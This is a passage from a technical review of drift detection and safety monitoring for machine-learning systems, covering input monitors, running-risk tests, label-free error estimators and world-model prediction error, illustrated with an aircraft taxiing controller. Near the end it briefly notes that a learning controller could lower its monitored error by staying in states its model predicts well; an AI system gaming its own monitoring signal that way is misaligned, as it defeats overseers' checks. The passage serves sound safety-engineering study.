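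In some natural data, the inputs and their relationship to the labels change together. Oda applied his monitor, which measures changes in P(X) and P(Y|X) separately, to INSECTS, a benchmark with five documented changes and a controlled temperature profile. At all five changes, the inputs shifted substantially, scoring 0.26 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 0.69, and P(Y|X) shifted too, scoring 0.13 to 0.24 on the same scale. A good input monitor should therefore have noticed every change, although it could not have established that P(Y|X) had changed. Five changes under a single controlled influence are weak evidence about brakes or barriers.

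In *Real vs. Virtual Drift* (2026), Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues looked for both kinds of drift in five real-world data streams: card payments, electricity prices, web traffic, forest cover and Nebraska weather. They divided each stream into batches and trained a model to predict labels from the input and the batch number. They could then label one batch's inputs by another batch's rule, and so change the inputs and the labelling rule, P(Y|X), independently. In the card-payment and web-traffic streams, P(Y|X) naturally changed too little to be useful, so they created a change by flipping labels.

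They then trained five types of model on 400 examples and tested each on 200 examples with no drift, real drift or virtual drift, repeating this 500 times per stream. Both kinds of drift reduced performance. Real drift did more damage on artificial streams, which matches the textbook view. On real-world streams, the effects were much weaker, and virtual drift was slightly more damaging for every type of model except the support vector machine, even though label flips had strengthened some of the real drift.

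This result favours input monitoring, because the kind of drift that inputs can reveal did slightly more damage. But it concerns ordinary prediction errors, which are common enough to measure in batches of 200. It doesn't show how often a controller's risk changes while its inputs stay the same. Such a change would also be hard to detect with this method if it affected only rare accidents, because the model that separates the two kinds of drift has to learn from labels.

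### Alarms at harmless changes

The opposite error is an alarm when the inputs have changed but the risk has not. *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* (Cloudera Fast Forward Labs, 2021) gives one common reason. Simple tests treat drift in every input as equally important, including inputs that hardly affect the model's decisions. A camera image contains thousands of such details. New paint on a hangar, for example, might shift the distribution of images without affecting the estimated position.

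*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied a classifier for 14 conditions using 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital system, taken before and after COVID-19 appeared. The combined detector compressed each image into a short numerical summary, added the classifier's outputs, and tested whether recent images differed from earlier ones. It detected the first wave of the pandemic after a delay, but the classifier's AUROC, averaged over the conditions, stayed roughly level throughout.

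Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor guide to data drift, and they recommend monitoring inputs as well, partly to prompt re-evaluation of the model. For detecting harm, the same result could also be read as an alarm with no measured loss of performance. Neither reading establishes whether patients were at greater risk, because AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks ill patients above healthy ones and doesn't depend on how many are ill. If twice as many patients are ill and the classifier misses the same fraction, it misses twice as many, with no change in AUROC. In further experiments with an altered mix of patients, scores for single conditions also changed more than the averages did.

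Those experiments show that an input alarm can be only loosely related to danger. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered the combined detector, but it took a 30% increase in patients aged 65 or over. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. Detection also depended on sample size. With 4,000 images the detector found a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 images no increase they tried came close to triggering it. The same shift could therefore trigger an alarm at a busy hospital but not at a small one.

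Large samples make alarms about harmless changes more likely. With enough data, a statistical test for whether two distributions differ at all will detect differences too small to matter. A better alarm would weight each movement by r_old and respond only when the input part of the risk exceeds the tolerance. This weighting needs the old risk for each condition, which is hard to know when harm is rare. By the rule of three, showing that the risk on a wet runway at dusk is no more than 5 in a million requires 600,000 such operations without an excursion.

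Alarms about harmless drift have drawbacks even when nobody stops the system. On Oda's stream with pure virtual drift, retraining after every alarm used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. For a controller, an unnecessary update could also introduce a fault.

### Alarms that nobody can check

Without labels, an operator usually can't tell a harmless alarm from a useful one. Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that drift detection is ill-posed because, outside artificial data, nobody has a record of when drift occurred. Researchers often cite the better performance of models that reset after an alarm as evidence that the detector works. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this a fallacy, because frequent retraining on recent data can help whether or not the alarms were right. On a stream of electricity prices, resetting a simple classifier whenever the drift detector DDM raised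 an alarm increased its accuracy from 76.3% to 82.4%, but simply repeating the last label was right 84.8% of the time.

They also show that an alarm depends on how the detector divides the data into "before" and "after". In their example, the mean of a quantity rises steadily from 0 to 10. A detector that splits the record in the middle compares averages of 2.5 and 7.5, so the change appears half as large as it was. Drift in practice is also gradual. A monitor that compares each week with the week before might never find a significant difference, while one that compares each week with the period covered by the original safety case would measure the whole change. The second monitor would also pick up seasonal changes, so it would need to compare each week with the same season in the original period to avoid alarms about harmless changes.

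### Why a model's errors and real drift need not coincide

Counting errors is an unreliable way to find real drift, even once labels arrive. In a 2023 paper, Hinder and colleagues prove that real drift can occur without a change in a model's loss, the average penalty for its errors, and that the loss can change without real drift. Their result contradicts Cloudera's report, which asserts that real drift always lowers a model's performance.

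Real drift can leave the loss unchanged. Suppose a model predicts a safe outcome on both wet mornings and wet evenings, which are equally common. At first it is wrong every wet morning and right every wet evening, and later it is right in the mornings and wrong in the evenings. P(Y|X) has reversed for both inputs, but the error rate is still 50%. The general proof relies on counting. A set of m inputs has 2^m possible yes-or-no labellings. If the class of models has limited complexity, the number of combinations of model and error count grows much more slowly with m. With enough inputs, two different labellings must therefore share the same best model and the same number of errors. Switching from one labelling to the other is real drift, but it doesn't change that model's loss.

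The loss can also rise when P(Y|X) has not changed. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the correct answer is "yes" if two readings have the same sign and "no" otherwise. While the first reading is always negative, the rule "yes if the second reading is negative" is always right. If the first reading becomes always positive, that rule is always wrong. The correct answer for each pair of readings has not changed, so the drift is purely virtual, but accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. In experiments with eight types of model and 11 datasets, virtual drift alone significantly reduced accuracy in all but two of the combinations.

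If the loss measures harm itself, a rise in the loss is a rise in risk whatever its cause, and drift that leaves the loss unchanged has not made the system more dangerous overall. But a safety monitor usually has to measure ordinary errors instead, and the error rate can stay level while risk grows. For example, if an aircraft's taxiing controller makes fewer position errors in the middle of the runway and equally more near the edge, its error rate doesn't change, but the aircraft is more likely to leave the runway.

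Error-counting detectors were also unreliable at identifying real drift. In their 2023 experiments, Hinder and colleagues built data streams with known stretches of no drift, virtual drift and real drift. On electricity price data, DDM paired with a nearest-neighbour model raised an alarm at 96% of the real drifts, but also in 90% of the stretches with only virtual drift and 77% of those with no drift. Its alarms therefore gave almost no indication of whether real drift had occurred. Some other combinations of detector and model did much better.

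### Measuring both parts once labels arrive

Oda's monitor, published in September 2026, is an attempt to distinguish the two kinds of change. It pools records from an old period and a recent one, then trains two classifiers to guess which period each record came from. One classifier gets only the input, and the other gets the input and the label. If the input alone allows good guesses, P(X) has changed. If adding the label improves the guesses, P(Y|X) has changed. In information theory the two scores are

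- I(Z; X), the information that the input X gives about the period Z
- I(Z; Y | X), the further information that the label Y gives once the input is known

The second score is exactly zero under pure virtual drift, given unlimited data and perfect classifiers. The two scores can sum to at most ln 2, or about 0.69, so when the input alone nearly identifies the period, the label can add little. A low second score then doesn't show that the drift is virtual, and the monitor reports that the periods are incomparable. This is the right response to the first icy runway, because calling the change virtual would imply that the old risk estimates still held.

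Oda compared the monitor with existing detectors on simulated streams of 20,000 samples, in which any change came in the middle. Two of the streams, SEA and STAGGER, had real drift, one had virtual drift and one had none. Each stream had ten runs.

| Detector | Data it uses | False alarms | Missed changes | Samples to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | errors | 18% | 60% on SEA | 56 to 5,320 |
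| DDM | errors | 65% | 5% | 21 to 660 |
| Page-Hinkley | errors | 13% | 5% | 90 to 690 |
| D3 | inputs | 0% | all real drift | 1,000 |
| Oda's monitor | inputs and labels | 0% | none | 500 to 1,650 |

D3, which tests whether old inputs can be told from new ones, found the virtual drift and missed every case of real drift, as the impossibility argument predicts. The error-based detectors could find real drift but had trouble avoiding false alarms. When Oda tuned Page-Hinkley until it raised no false alarms on the streams without drift, it missed every change in SEA. No setting he tried stopped DDM from raising false alarms. His own monitor raised none in 40 runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

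In Oda's tests, late labels delayed the detection of real drift but not of virtual drift, which the monitor detects using an input score that needs no labels. The monitor still raised no false alarms.

For the taxiing controller, the monitor's usefulness would depend on the choice of label. If the label is whether an excursion occurred, the second score would be almost useless even after worn brakes raised the excursion rate a hundredfold, because 1,000 operations would contain 0.1 excursions on average. If the label is the aircraft's true position, measured independently, every operation would supply a useful label, and the monitor could detect that the neural network's estimates had become less accurate on the same images. It would still miss the worn brakes, because they affect neither the position estimates nor the aircraft's true position until an emergency stop fails.

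## Can a system's error rate be estimated without labels?

An input monitor can show that conditions have changed, but an operator needs to know whether the controller now makes more mistakes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of current practice, concludes that existing approaches detect visible changes better than they show whether those changes do harm. Several methods try to estimate errors from unlabelled data. One of the most carefully argued adapts a test designed for real labels.

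### The running-risk test

Podkopaev and Ramdas turned their definition of a harmful shift into an alarm. They start with a loss, which can be any measure of error with a fixed range, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The running risk is the expected loss averaged over all time steps since deployment. The test has three steps:

1. Before deployment, measure the loss on a labelled sample and compute an upper bound on the old risk.
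2. As labels arrive in service, keep updating a lower bound on the running risk.
3. Raise the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

In one of their simulations, a sample of 1,000 labelled examples put the upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk, and the tolerance was 5 points. With a measured error rate of 10%, the alarm would sound once the lower bound passed about 17.5%. If the true old rate was also 10%, a rise to 16% would exceed the tolerance and count as harmful, but the test would probably never detect it. A larger labelled sample would shrink the range of harmful increases that the test misses.

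The lower bound needs special care because the monitor checks it repeatedly, and an ordinary confidence bound has its stated error rate only for a sample size chosen in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated coin flips with a 60% chance of heads and computed an ordinary lower bound with a nominal error rate of 10%. The bound was too high about 10% of the time when they checked it once, but when they checked it after every flip, the chance that it had been too high at some point soon exceeded 10%. A monitor that relied on such a bound would raise far too many false alarms in a healthy system.

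A time-uniform bound solves the problem by limiting the chance of *ever* being wrong:

P(the lower bound exceeds the true risk at any time) ≤ δ

One way to build such a bound is to imagine a gambler who bets that the risk is above some value m, at odds that would be fair if the risk were exactly m. If the risk is m or lower, the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 100. Doing so is therefore good evidence that the risk is above m, no matter when the game stops. The lower bound is the highest m rejected by this test. The evidence rule applied earlier to excursions uses the same principle. The betting bound assumes a constant risk in service, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different time-uniform bound when the risk drifts.

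If no harmful shift occurs, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm is at most a preset limit, such as 5%. This guarantee holds for any type of shift, as long as the observations are independent. Camera images taken a tenth of a second apart are not independent, so for the taxiing controller, each taxi operation would need to count as one observation.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a network trained to read clean handwritten digits. Of the distortions they applied, only shifting the digits' position consistently raised the error rate beyond the 10-point tolerance, although people would arguably find this distortion the mildest. The test did not raise an alarm for changes that an input monitor could easily have flagged.

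A running average has a drawback for safety, because a long good record dilutes recent errors. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 100,000 operations and then jumps to 30%. The average takes another 60,000 operations to reach 17.5%, whereas a test begun at the change would need only a few hundred. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising the alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm, which is only 20 steps if δ is 5%. To average at least a year between false alarms at 1,000 operations a day, δ would have to be about 1 in 365,000. The evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so each test would take roughly four times as long as at 5%.

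The labels can arrive late, but they have to arrive. The methods below replace them with something computed from the inputs.

### Using the model's own confidence

Many classifiers attach a confidence to each answer. If a model is calibrated, its answers at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, so its average confidence equals its accuracy, which can then be estimated without labels. But a model calibrated on old data rarely stays calibrated after the data shifts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) notes that purely label-free monitors need assumptions about calibration to guarantee a limit on false alarms.

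In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed a simple improvement called average thresholded confidence. The method uses a labelled sample from before deployment to measure the model's error rate, say 10%, and then sets the confidence threshold that 10% of those examples fall below, perhaps 0.7. The estimated error rate in service is the share of unlabelled examples below that threshold, so if 18% fall below 0.7, the estimate is 18%.

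The threshold doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones. Some answers below it are right and some above it are wrong, and the two groups cancel out in the original sample. In general,

estimated error − true error = P(below threshold and right) − P(above threshold and wrong)

The estimate therefore stays accurate as long as the two groups remain equal in size.

This method works well on many image collections. On new versions of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the better variant's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Using the model's average confidence to estimate accuracy gave an average error of 6 points, even after Garg and colleagues recalibrated the model on old data. The method did much worse when familiar categories contained new subtypes, such as dog breeds missing from the training data. In four such tests, its average error ranged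 from 6.6 to 18.3 points, though the alternatives did even worse.

Garg and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no method of this kind can determine the new accuracy from the old labelled distribution and the new input distribution unless the two also determine the new P(Y|X). Assuming virtual drift is enough, provided the old data cover the new inputs. Assuming label shift is also enough. Under label shift, outcomes become more or less common, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. The same unlabelled data can be consistent with both assumptions, even when they lead to different estimates of accuracy.

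A change in a system's inputs may not show whether its error rate has risen or fallen. In a hypothetical clinic, software diagnoses flu in everyone who coughs. At first, half the patients have flu, 90% of them cough, and 30% of the other patients cough too, so the software is wrong for 20% of patients. Later, the share of patients who cough rises from 60% to 78%. If this is because other clinics have started referring coughing patients, the chance that a coughing patient has flu is unchanged and the error rate has risen to about 22%. If the cause is a flu epidemic, 80% of patients now have flu and the error rate has fallen to 14%.

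In a simplified model, Garg and colleagues found that thresholded confidence overestimates accuracy when a reliable clue that the classifier partly depends on becomes weaker. It also cannot detect pure real drift, because no function of the inputs alone can. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms this for confidence scores on loan data.

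### Training a second model to predict errors

A model's confidence comes from the same training that produced its errors. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a separate model, the error estimator, to predict how wrong the main model will be on each input. Predicting the error can be easier than the original task. For example, it may be simple to learn that wet, dark images lead to large errors in estimating an aircraft's position, even though estimating the position from such images is hard.

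Amoukou and colleagues found that the running-risk test is unreliable when it uses estimated errors in place of real ones, because their estimators predicted the size of errors poorly. R-squared, the share of the variation in errors that an estimator explains, was below 0.3 throughout their main tests on tabular data. However, an estimator that gets the sizes wrong may still rank inputs usefully, so they instead counted how many inputs it placed in a high-error group.

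This requires two thresholds, one for a large true error and one for a large estimated error. Amoukou and colleagues try a grid of threshold pairs on labelled data. For each pair, they calculate the power, which is the share of large errors that the estimator flags, and the false-discovery proportion, which is the share of flagged inputs whose errors are not large. They discard pairs with a false-discovery proportion above 0.2 and keep the remaining pair with the highest power.

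Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration images have large position errors. The estimator flags 80 images, of which 64 have large errors and 16 do not. Its power is 64% and its false-discovery proportion is 20%. Later, it flags 150 of every 1,000 images in service. If no more than 16 of these are false discoveries, at least 134 have large errors. The more sensitive version of the test compares 134 with the original 64, after adding time-uniform margins for chance, and raises the alarm.

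This conclusion depends on the false-alarm guarantee, which assumes that flagged images with small errors make up no larger a share of the running total in service than they did in calibration. If all 70 extra flags came from such images, the number of correctly flagged large errors would still be 64, and the alarm would be false.

Amoukou and colleagues found that this assumption held in only about half of their cases. In the others, the excess was often below one percentage point. They regard such violations as minor, and a tolerance larger than the excess would offset them. But their main comparisons used zero tolerance, and with that setting even a small excess would eventually cause a false alarm, because the margins for chance shrink as data accumulate.

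Their first large experiment used four datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals. They removed some kinds of examples from the training data so that the main model would perform poorly on them, then gradually brought those examples back. The estimators' power ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 both on the original data and after the shift. The false-discovery proportion almost always stayed below 0.25 but sometimes reached 0.4.

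The threshold method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Feeding estimated errors directly into the running-risk test detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. These figures somewhat overstate the performance of both methods, because Amoukou and colleagues judged each against a version of the same test that used true errors. With true errors, the threshold test classed 2,971 of the 7,273 shifts as harmful, while the test based on average error classed only 1,218. An operator who cares about average error could therefore consider many of the threshold method's correct alarms unnecessary.

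The test on natural shifts was harder. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model on each US state's 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and to later years. The threshold method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 2% of its alarms were false. The direct method detected 1%. In this setting, the threshold method's alarms are fairly trustworthy, but the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that no harmful shift occurred. The theory also limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the method will detect harmful shifts.

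This method also fails under real drift. If the same image now leads to larger errors than before, perhaps because someone moved the camera's mounting without updating the conversion from image to position, the estimator still predicts the old error.

### Looking for disagreement between models

Another approach tracks disagreement between two models trained on the same data, without estimating the error itself. The models tend to agree on familiar inputs and may give different answers on unfamiliar ones, so growing disagreement can be a warning sign.

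*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) describes an early method that detects drift from disagreement between two models, a "teacher" and a "student". The teacher is the model in service, and the student is trained on the same inputs to reproduce the teacher's predictions. Both models then make a prediction for each new input, and each disagreement counts as an error in the Page-Hinkley test, an ordinary error-based detector. After an alarm, an operator obtains a new batch of labels and retrains both models.

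Cerqueira and colleagues tested STUDD on 19 data streams, using Cohen's kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a stream of insect recordings with an artificial sudden change, a model that was never updated scored 0.56, while STUDD scored 0.79, the same as a detector that had every label immediately. On a stream from a bicycle-rental system, STUDD scored 0.02, the same as the model that was never updated, while the detector with labels scored 0.31. STUDD raised no alarm on this stream because the student still copied the teacher's predictions closely enough after the change had ruined them.

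On seven of the 19 streams, STUDD matched the never-updated model in both score and label use, which suggests that it raised no alarms on them. Retraining didn't always help, so raising no alarm was sometimes right. On a stream of chemical sensor readings, STUDD did raise alarms, and retraining left it with a score of 0.32, below the never-updated model's 0.38. STUDD used fewer labels than any other adaptive method, but on average its predictions ranked below all of theirs. These scores also depend on how much retraining helped, so they are only indirect evidence that the alarms came at the right times.

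A single student model can share its teacher's mistakes, so researchers have tried to make disagreement more informative by searching for it. The Detectron method trains new models to match the original on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. If they disagree widely, the old data did not determine the right answers in the new conditions. Amoukou and colleagues tested Detectron on a health dataset and found that it detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. They explain the false alarms with the example of a perfect classifier whose inputs move into a new region. The classifier still gets every answer right, but another model can match it on all the old data and contradict it in the new region.

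Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed a cheaper method, D3M, that needs no training data after deployment. It has three stages:

1. **Train.** Fit a network whose last layer produces a probability distribution instead of a single set of scores. Sampling from this distribution gives many plausible versions of the model, and the system acts on their average prediction.
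2. **Calibrate.** Take a batch of old inputs without labels. For each sampled version, count how often it disagrees with the average prediction, and record the highest disagreement rate. Repeat this with many batches to find the normal range.
3. **Deploy.** Do the same with a batch of new inputs. Raise the alarm if the highest disagreement rate is above, say, the 90th percentile of the old ones.

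D3M can work with very small batches. On microscope slides from a new hospital, where the model was known to perform worse, it detected the change in 89% of trials with 10 images and 99% with 50. On heart-disease records from 50 patients, it averaged 69%, but with a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs, so a single installation might do far better or worse. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this noise and report that one setting, the sampling temperature, can push detection to 100%, but only by raising the false-alarm rate to a similar extreme.

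Their hospital experiment is closer to real monitoring. They trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. Its performance barely changed in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. They also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with a growing share of patients of other ages. Its performance fell, and D3M detected the change.

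The proof that disagreement indicates a rise in errors assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same, which excludes real drift. Nguyen and colleagues also identify a case of virtual drift that D3M can miss. Suppose two alternatives to the taxiing controller's network fit the old data about equally well. Alternative A disagrees with the network on 2% of old images and 6% of images from new conditions, while alternative B disagrees on 8% of the old images and 1% of the new ones. If A is right, the network's error rate has tripled, but the highest disagreement has fallen from 8% to 6%, so D3M raises no alarm. More data from the new conditions would not help, but a more accurate original network would, because fewer alternatives would fit the old data.

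D3M also treats uncertainty as deterioration. Its theory defines a harmful shift as one where models that fit the old data disagree more than before, whether or not the deployed model is wrong. Raising an alarm on this basis is sensible when a system encounters its first icy runway, but the alarm doesn't measure how many errors the system makes.

### Changed conditions or faulty data?

Even a method that assumes the right answers are stable has to identify the source of a change in the recorded inputs. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) separate changes in the population from faults in the pipeline that records it. Their main example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people have lost interest, in which case more of them will leave, or because a faulty database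 join has replaced some listening counts with zeros, which does not affect how many leave.

Each explanation calls for a different estimate. If people have changed, an analyst can estimate current performance with importance weighting, which takes old records with known outcomes and gives more weight to inactive subscribers. This assumes that P(Y|X) hasn't changed. If the records are faulty, the analyst should keep the old subscribers and their outcomes but alter their listening counts. Optimal transport does something similar by matching new records to old ones and carrying over the old outcomes.

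Leest and colleagues compared the methods on the F1 score, a measure of classification performance from 0 to 1. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A database join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for the change it assumed but was worse than doing nothing for the other change. When both changes occurred together, doing nothing was best.

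Their solution uses information about the pipeline, such as a flag for each failed join, the age of a stored activity summary or the software version that produced a value. They reproduce the observed faults in old labelled data, then reweight those data to match the current population, using only variables that the faults did not affect. They run the model on the modified data and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. They call this counterfactual because it estimates how the model would have performed on the old cases under the new conditions. The same procedure can estimate how much performance would improve if engineers repaired only one of the faults.

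Across 12 datasets with simulated missing values, the combined method's average error in estimating F1 was 0.026, compared with 0.040 for importance weighting and 0.048 for assuming no change. These experiments assumed that engineers had correctly identified every fault, which favoured the combined method. In another test with four simultaneous faults, its estimates got worse as more of the faults went unidentified.

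Leest and colleagues then followed the subscriber model over 12 weeks and introduced five faults. In week 6, a failed join affected many records, but repairing it would have gained little. A less conspicuous error in payment categories mattered more. In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply and the method did not detect it. The injected faults did not cause the fall, which coincided with a near doubling of the share of subscribers who left. Outcome labels took 37 days to arrive, so an operator relying on the estimate could have been unaware of the problem for more than a month.

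The distinction also matters for the taxiing controller. Fog and condensation on the camera lens can produce similar images. Records from past foggy days would help engineers estimate performance in fog, but could mislead them about a wet lens, because aircraft taxi slowly in fog and at normal speed on a clear day. To estimate performance with a wet lens, engineers could blur stored images from clear days, for which they know the true positions, and run the network on them. To know which method to use, they would need separate evidence of the cause, such as images from a second camera.

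Misreading the cause can do lasting damage to a learning controller. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that an error-rate detector can confuse corrupted data with real drift, and that adapting to corruption is a mistake. A controller that learned to compensate for a wet lens might steer badly once someone wiped the lens.

### Estimating errors that have hardly ever happened

The published tests involve errors that are common enough to study, but excursions are too rare. If the controller meets its target, a million labelled taxi operations contain about one excursion, and none of these methods can learn much from one example.

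If the label is "excursion" and only one operation in a million is an excursion, a model that always predicts "no excursion" is right 99.9999% of the time. A student model would copy it perfectly, and nearly all plausible alternatives fitted to the same data would make the same prediction, so neither STUDD nor D3M would find any disagreement. Thresholded confidence would need a threshold that one operation in a million fell below, so a single operation would determine it. Amoukou and colleagues' rule would reject any estimator that flagged even one harmless operation along with the excursion, since half of its flags would then be false. An estimator that flagged only the excursion would have a measured power of 100%, but this would not show whether it could recognise another excursion.

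An operator could instead estimate the rate of large position errors, which are more common. This would be useful if the main danger were that the system operated more often in conditions already known to be difficult, such as a wet runway at dusk. But large position errors are only a proxy, and the ones that lead to excursions may have different causes from the ordinary errors in the training data.

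These estimates can also become wrong when the model keeps learning. Garg and colleagues assume a fixed classifier, and an error estimator is likewise fitted to the errors of a particular model. If the taxiing network starts to train on its own predictions, it could become more confident without becoming more accurate. Suppose 10% of its answers used to fall below the confidence threshold and now only 4% do. The estimated error rate then falls to 4%, even if the network is still wrong 10% of the time. Recalibrating after every update would prevent this, but it requires new labels each time.

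The most dangerous case is a controller that is confidently wrong. Suppose a contractor paints a bright temporary line a few metres from the faded centreline, and the network follows the new line. The image is sharp and the light is good, so confidence is high and thresholded confidence counts the answer as right. An error estimator that has learned to associate sharp lines with small errors predicts a small error. The student agrees with the teacher because it imitates it. D3M's sampled versions probably agree too, because they differ only in the last layer and share the same learned image features. The estimated error rate could even fall, since the new line is easier to see than the old one.

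A plain input monitor might raise an alarm at the new paint, but it might also raise one at a harmless change, such as new paint on a hangar. Methods that try to flag only harmful shifts are meant to suppress alarms about harmless changes, but here they would suppress one that mattered. An operator can reasonably investigate when estimated error rises, but a low estimate is not a good reason to dismiss an input alarm when the data behind the estimate do not include the feared accident.

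## What does a controller's own operation reveal?

When a program reads X-rays, it may take weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right. When a controller acts, its sensors record the process's response almost at once. If a model has predicted that response, the next measurement serves as the prediction's label. Every operation provides this label without anyone having to supply it, but the label shows only how the process responded to the action, not whether harm followed.

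### Predicting the next state

The state is whatever the system measures about itself and its surroundings, such as position, heading and speed. Let f be a model that predicts the next state from the current state s and the action a. The one-step prediction error is

e(t) = | s(t+1) − f(s(t), a(t)) |

Some prediction error is normal, since sensors are noisy and no model is perfect. A persistent rise in that error means either that the process now responds differently or that the system has entered states that the model predicts poorly.

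An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared should stop in v²/2a, or 25 metres. In this example, each stop counts as one step, and actual stopping distances vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 2 metres. If wear then reduces the braking force by 10%, the average stop lengthens to 27.8 metres. One stop of that length is weak evidence of wear, because good brakes would produce one at least as long about 8% of the time. But when the average of a measurement shifts by d standard deviations, the evidence for the shift grows by d²/2 per measurement on average. Here d is 1.4, so each stop adds nearly 1, and the evidence reaches the alarm level of 4.6 used earlier for excursions after about five stops, whereas counting excursions takes 12 million operations to reveal a doubling of the risk.

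*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) describes the general aim as quickly detecting changes caused by wear, weather or other actors, with few false alarms. Domberg and Schildbach (2025) tried this with learned controllers in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*. Some of these controllers train with the help of a world model, a neural network that predicts how the state will respond to actions. Developers usually discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach kept it running. It predicted the next 16 steps, and they averaged the prediction errors once those steps had passed.

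Increasing gravity by 50% in a simulation made a walking figure drop to its knees and keep tripping, and the prediction error rose with each fall. Tripling the gear ratio in a robot arm's elbow more than doubled the average error. Hitting a real quadcopter with a broomstick produced a clear peak in the error until the craft regained its balance. Some other changes were indistinguishable from noise in the average error but often still visible in the errors for single variables. A fault in one joint mainly disturbs the predictions for that joint, so averaging over the whole body dilutes its effect.

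### What the prediction error leaves out

A large prediction error does not always mean danger. A stop that is 2.8 metres too long is harmless with 200 metres of clear taxiway ahead, and new brakes that shorten the stop by 2.8 metres produce the same absolute error. Throughout its flight, the real quadcopter climbed more slowly than its world model predicted, but it still flew its course. Domberg and Schildbach warn against reading prediction error as a direct measure of safety and suggest using knowledge of the task to weight it. In a car, for example, an error in sideways position should get more weight than one in forward position, because the driver can correct forward errors more easily.

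A small prediction error doesn't mean the system is safe either, because the recorded state may not include the hazard. In the earlier example of emergency brakes that failed only at full force, the model would predict every ordinary stop correctly. The misleading painted line would also go undetected if the recorded state were the network's own estimate of the distance to the centreline. If the network measured that distance from the new line instead, steering left would still change the estimate as predicted, so the aircraft could approach the edge of the runway with almost no prediction error.

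*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) identifies a fault in the learned model itself, which can respond too weakly to the action. Given an action unlike any in the training data, a model with this fault predicts a next state that looks familiar. A monitor that checks only whether predicted states look familiar then raises no alarm, even though the prediction is badly wrong. Comparing the prediction with the actual next state would expose the error, but only after the controller has acted.

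### When the controller is still learning

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a follow-up to the world-model experiments, uses a fixed alarm threshold. This is reasonable for a fully trained model, whose errors stay nearly flat. While an agent is still learning, its model's errors normally rise and fall, and Yang (2026) explains in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* that a fixed threshold then raises false alarms at these ordinary changes.

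Yang's detector compares each error with the agent's own recent errors. Let z(t) be the number of standard deviations by which the latest error exceeds the mean of a trailing window of 100 readings. The detector keeps a running total,

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − 0.5),

and raises an alarm when S exceeds 8. Subtracting 0.5 each time keeps small fluctuations from adding up. When Yang doubled gravity for a simulated walker, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames later in each of three runs, with no false alarms before the change.

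The moving baseline also hides slow deterioration, just as comparing each week's inputs with the previous week's would. Suppose the error rises by a thousandth of a standard deviation with each reading. The window's mean lags about 55 readings behind, so z averages 0.055, far below the 0.5 that the detector subtracts. After 10,000 readings the error is ten standard deviations above where it began, but the total has had no tendency to grow. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work.

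Learning can hide a change in another way. Once the world model has learned that stops now take 27.8 metres, its error returns to normal, although the brakes are as worn as before. Engineers could avoid this by keeping a frozen copy of the model from the time of the original safety case and tracking its errors as well. The frozen copy's error would grow as the brakes slowly wore.

A learning controller changes which states it visits, and this alone can change the frozen copy's average error. Suppose the frozen model is off by 1 metre on average for slow stops and by 3 metres for fast ones, which were rare in its training data. If the controller learns to taxi faster, and fast stops rise from 10% to 40% of the total, the average error rises from 1.2 to 1.8 metres. The error rises even though the brakes have not changed, because the controller has caused virtual drift in its own inputs.

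Comparing slow stops with earlier slow stops, and fast stops with earlier fast stops, would show that the error had not changed in either group. That rules out the brakes as the cause, but the faster taxiing may itself be dangerous, so engineers need to track the mix of states as well as the error within each. A controller could also lower its average error just by staying in states that the model predicts well, which is one reason to be cautious about training a controller on its own monitoring signal.

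### Does the unfamiliar situation matter for the task?

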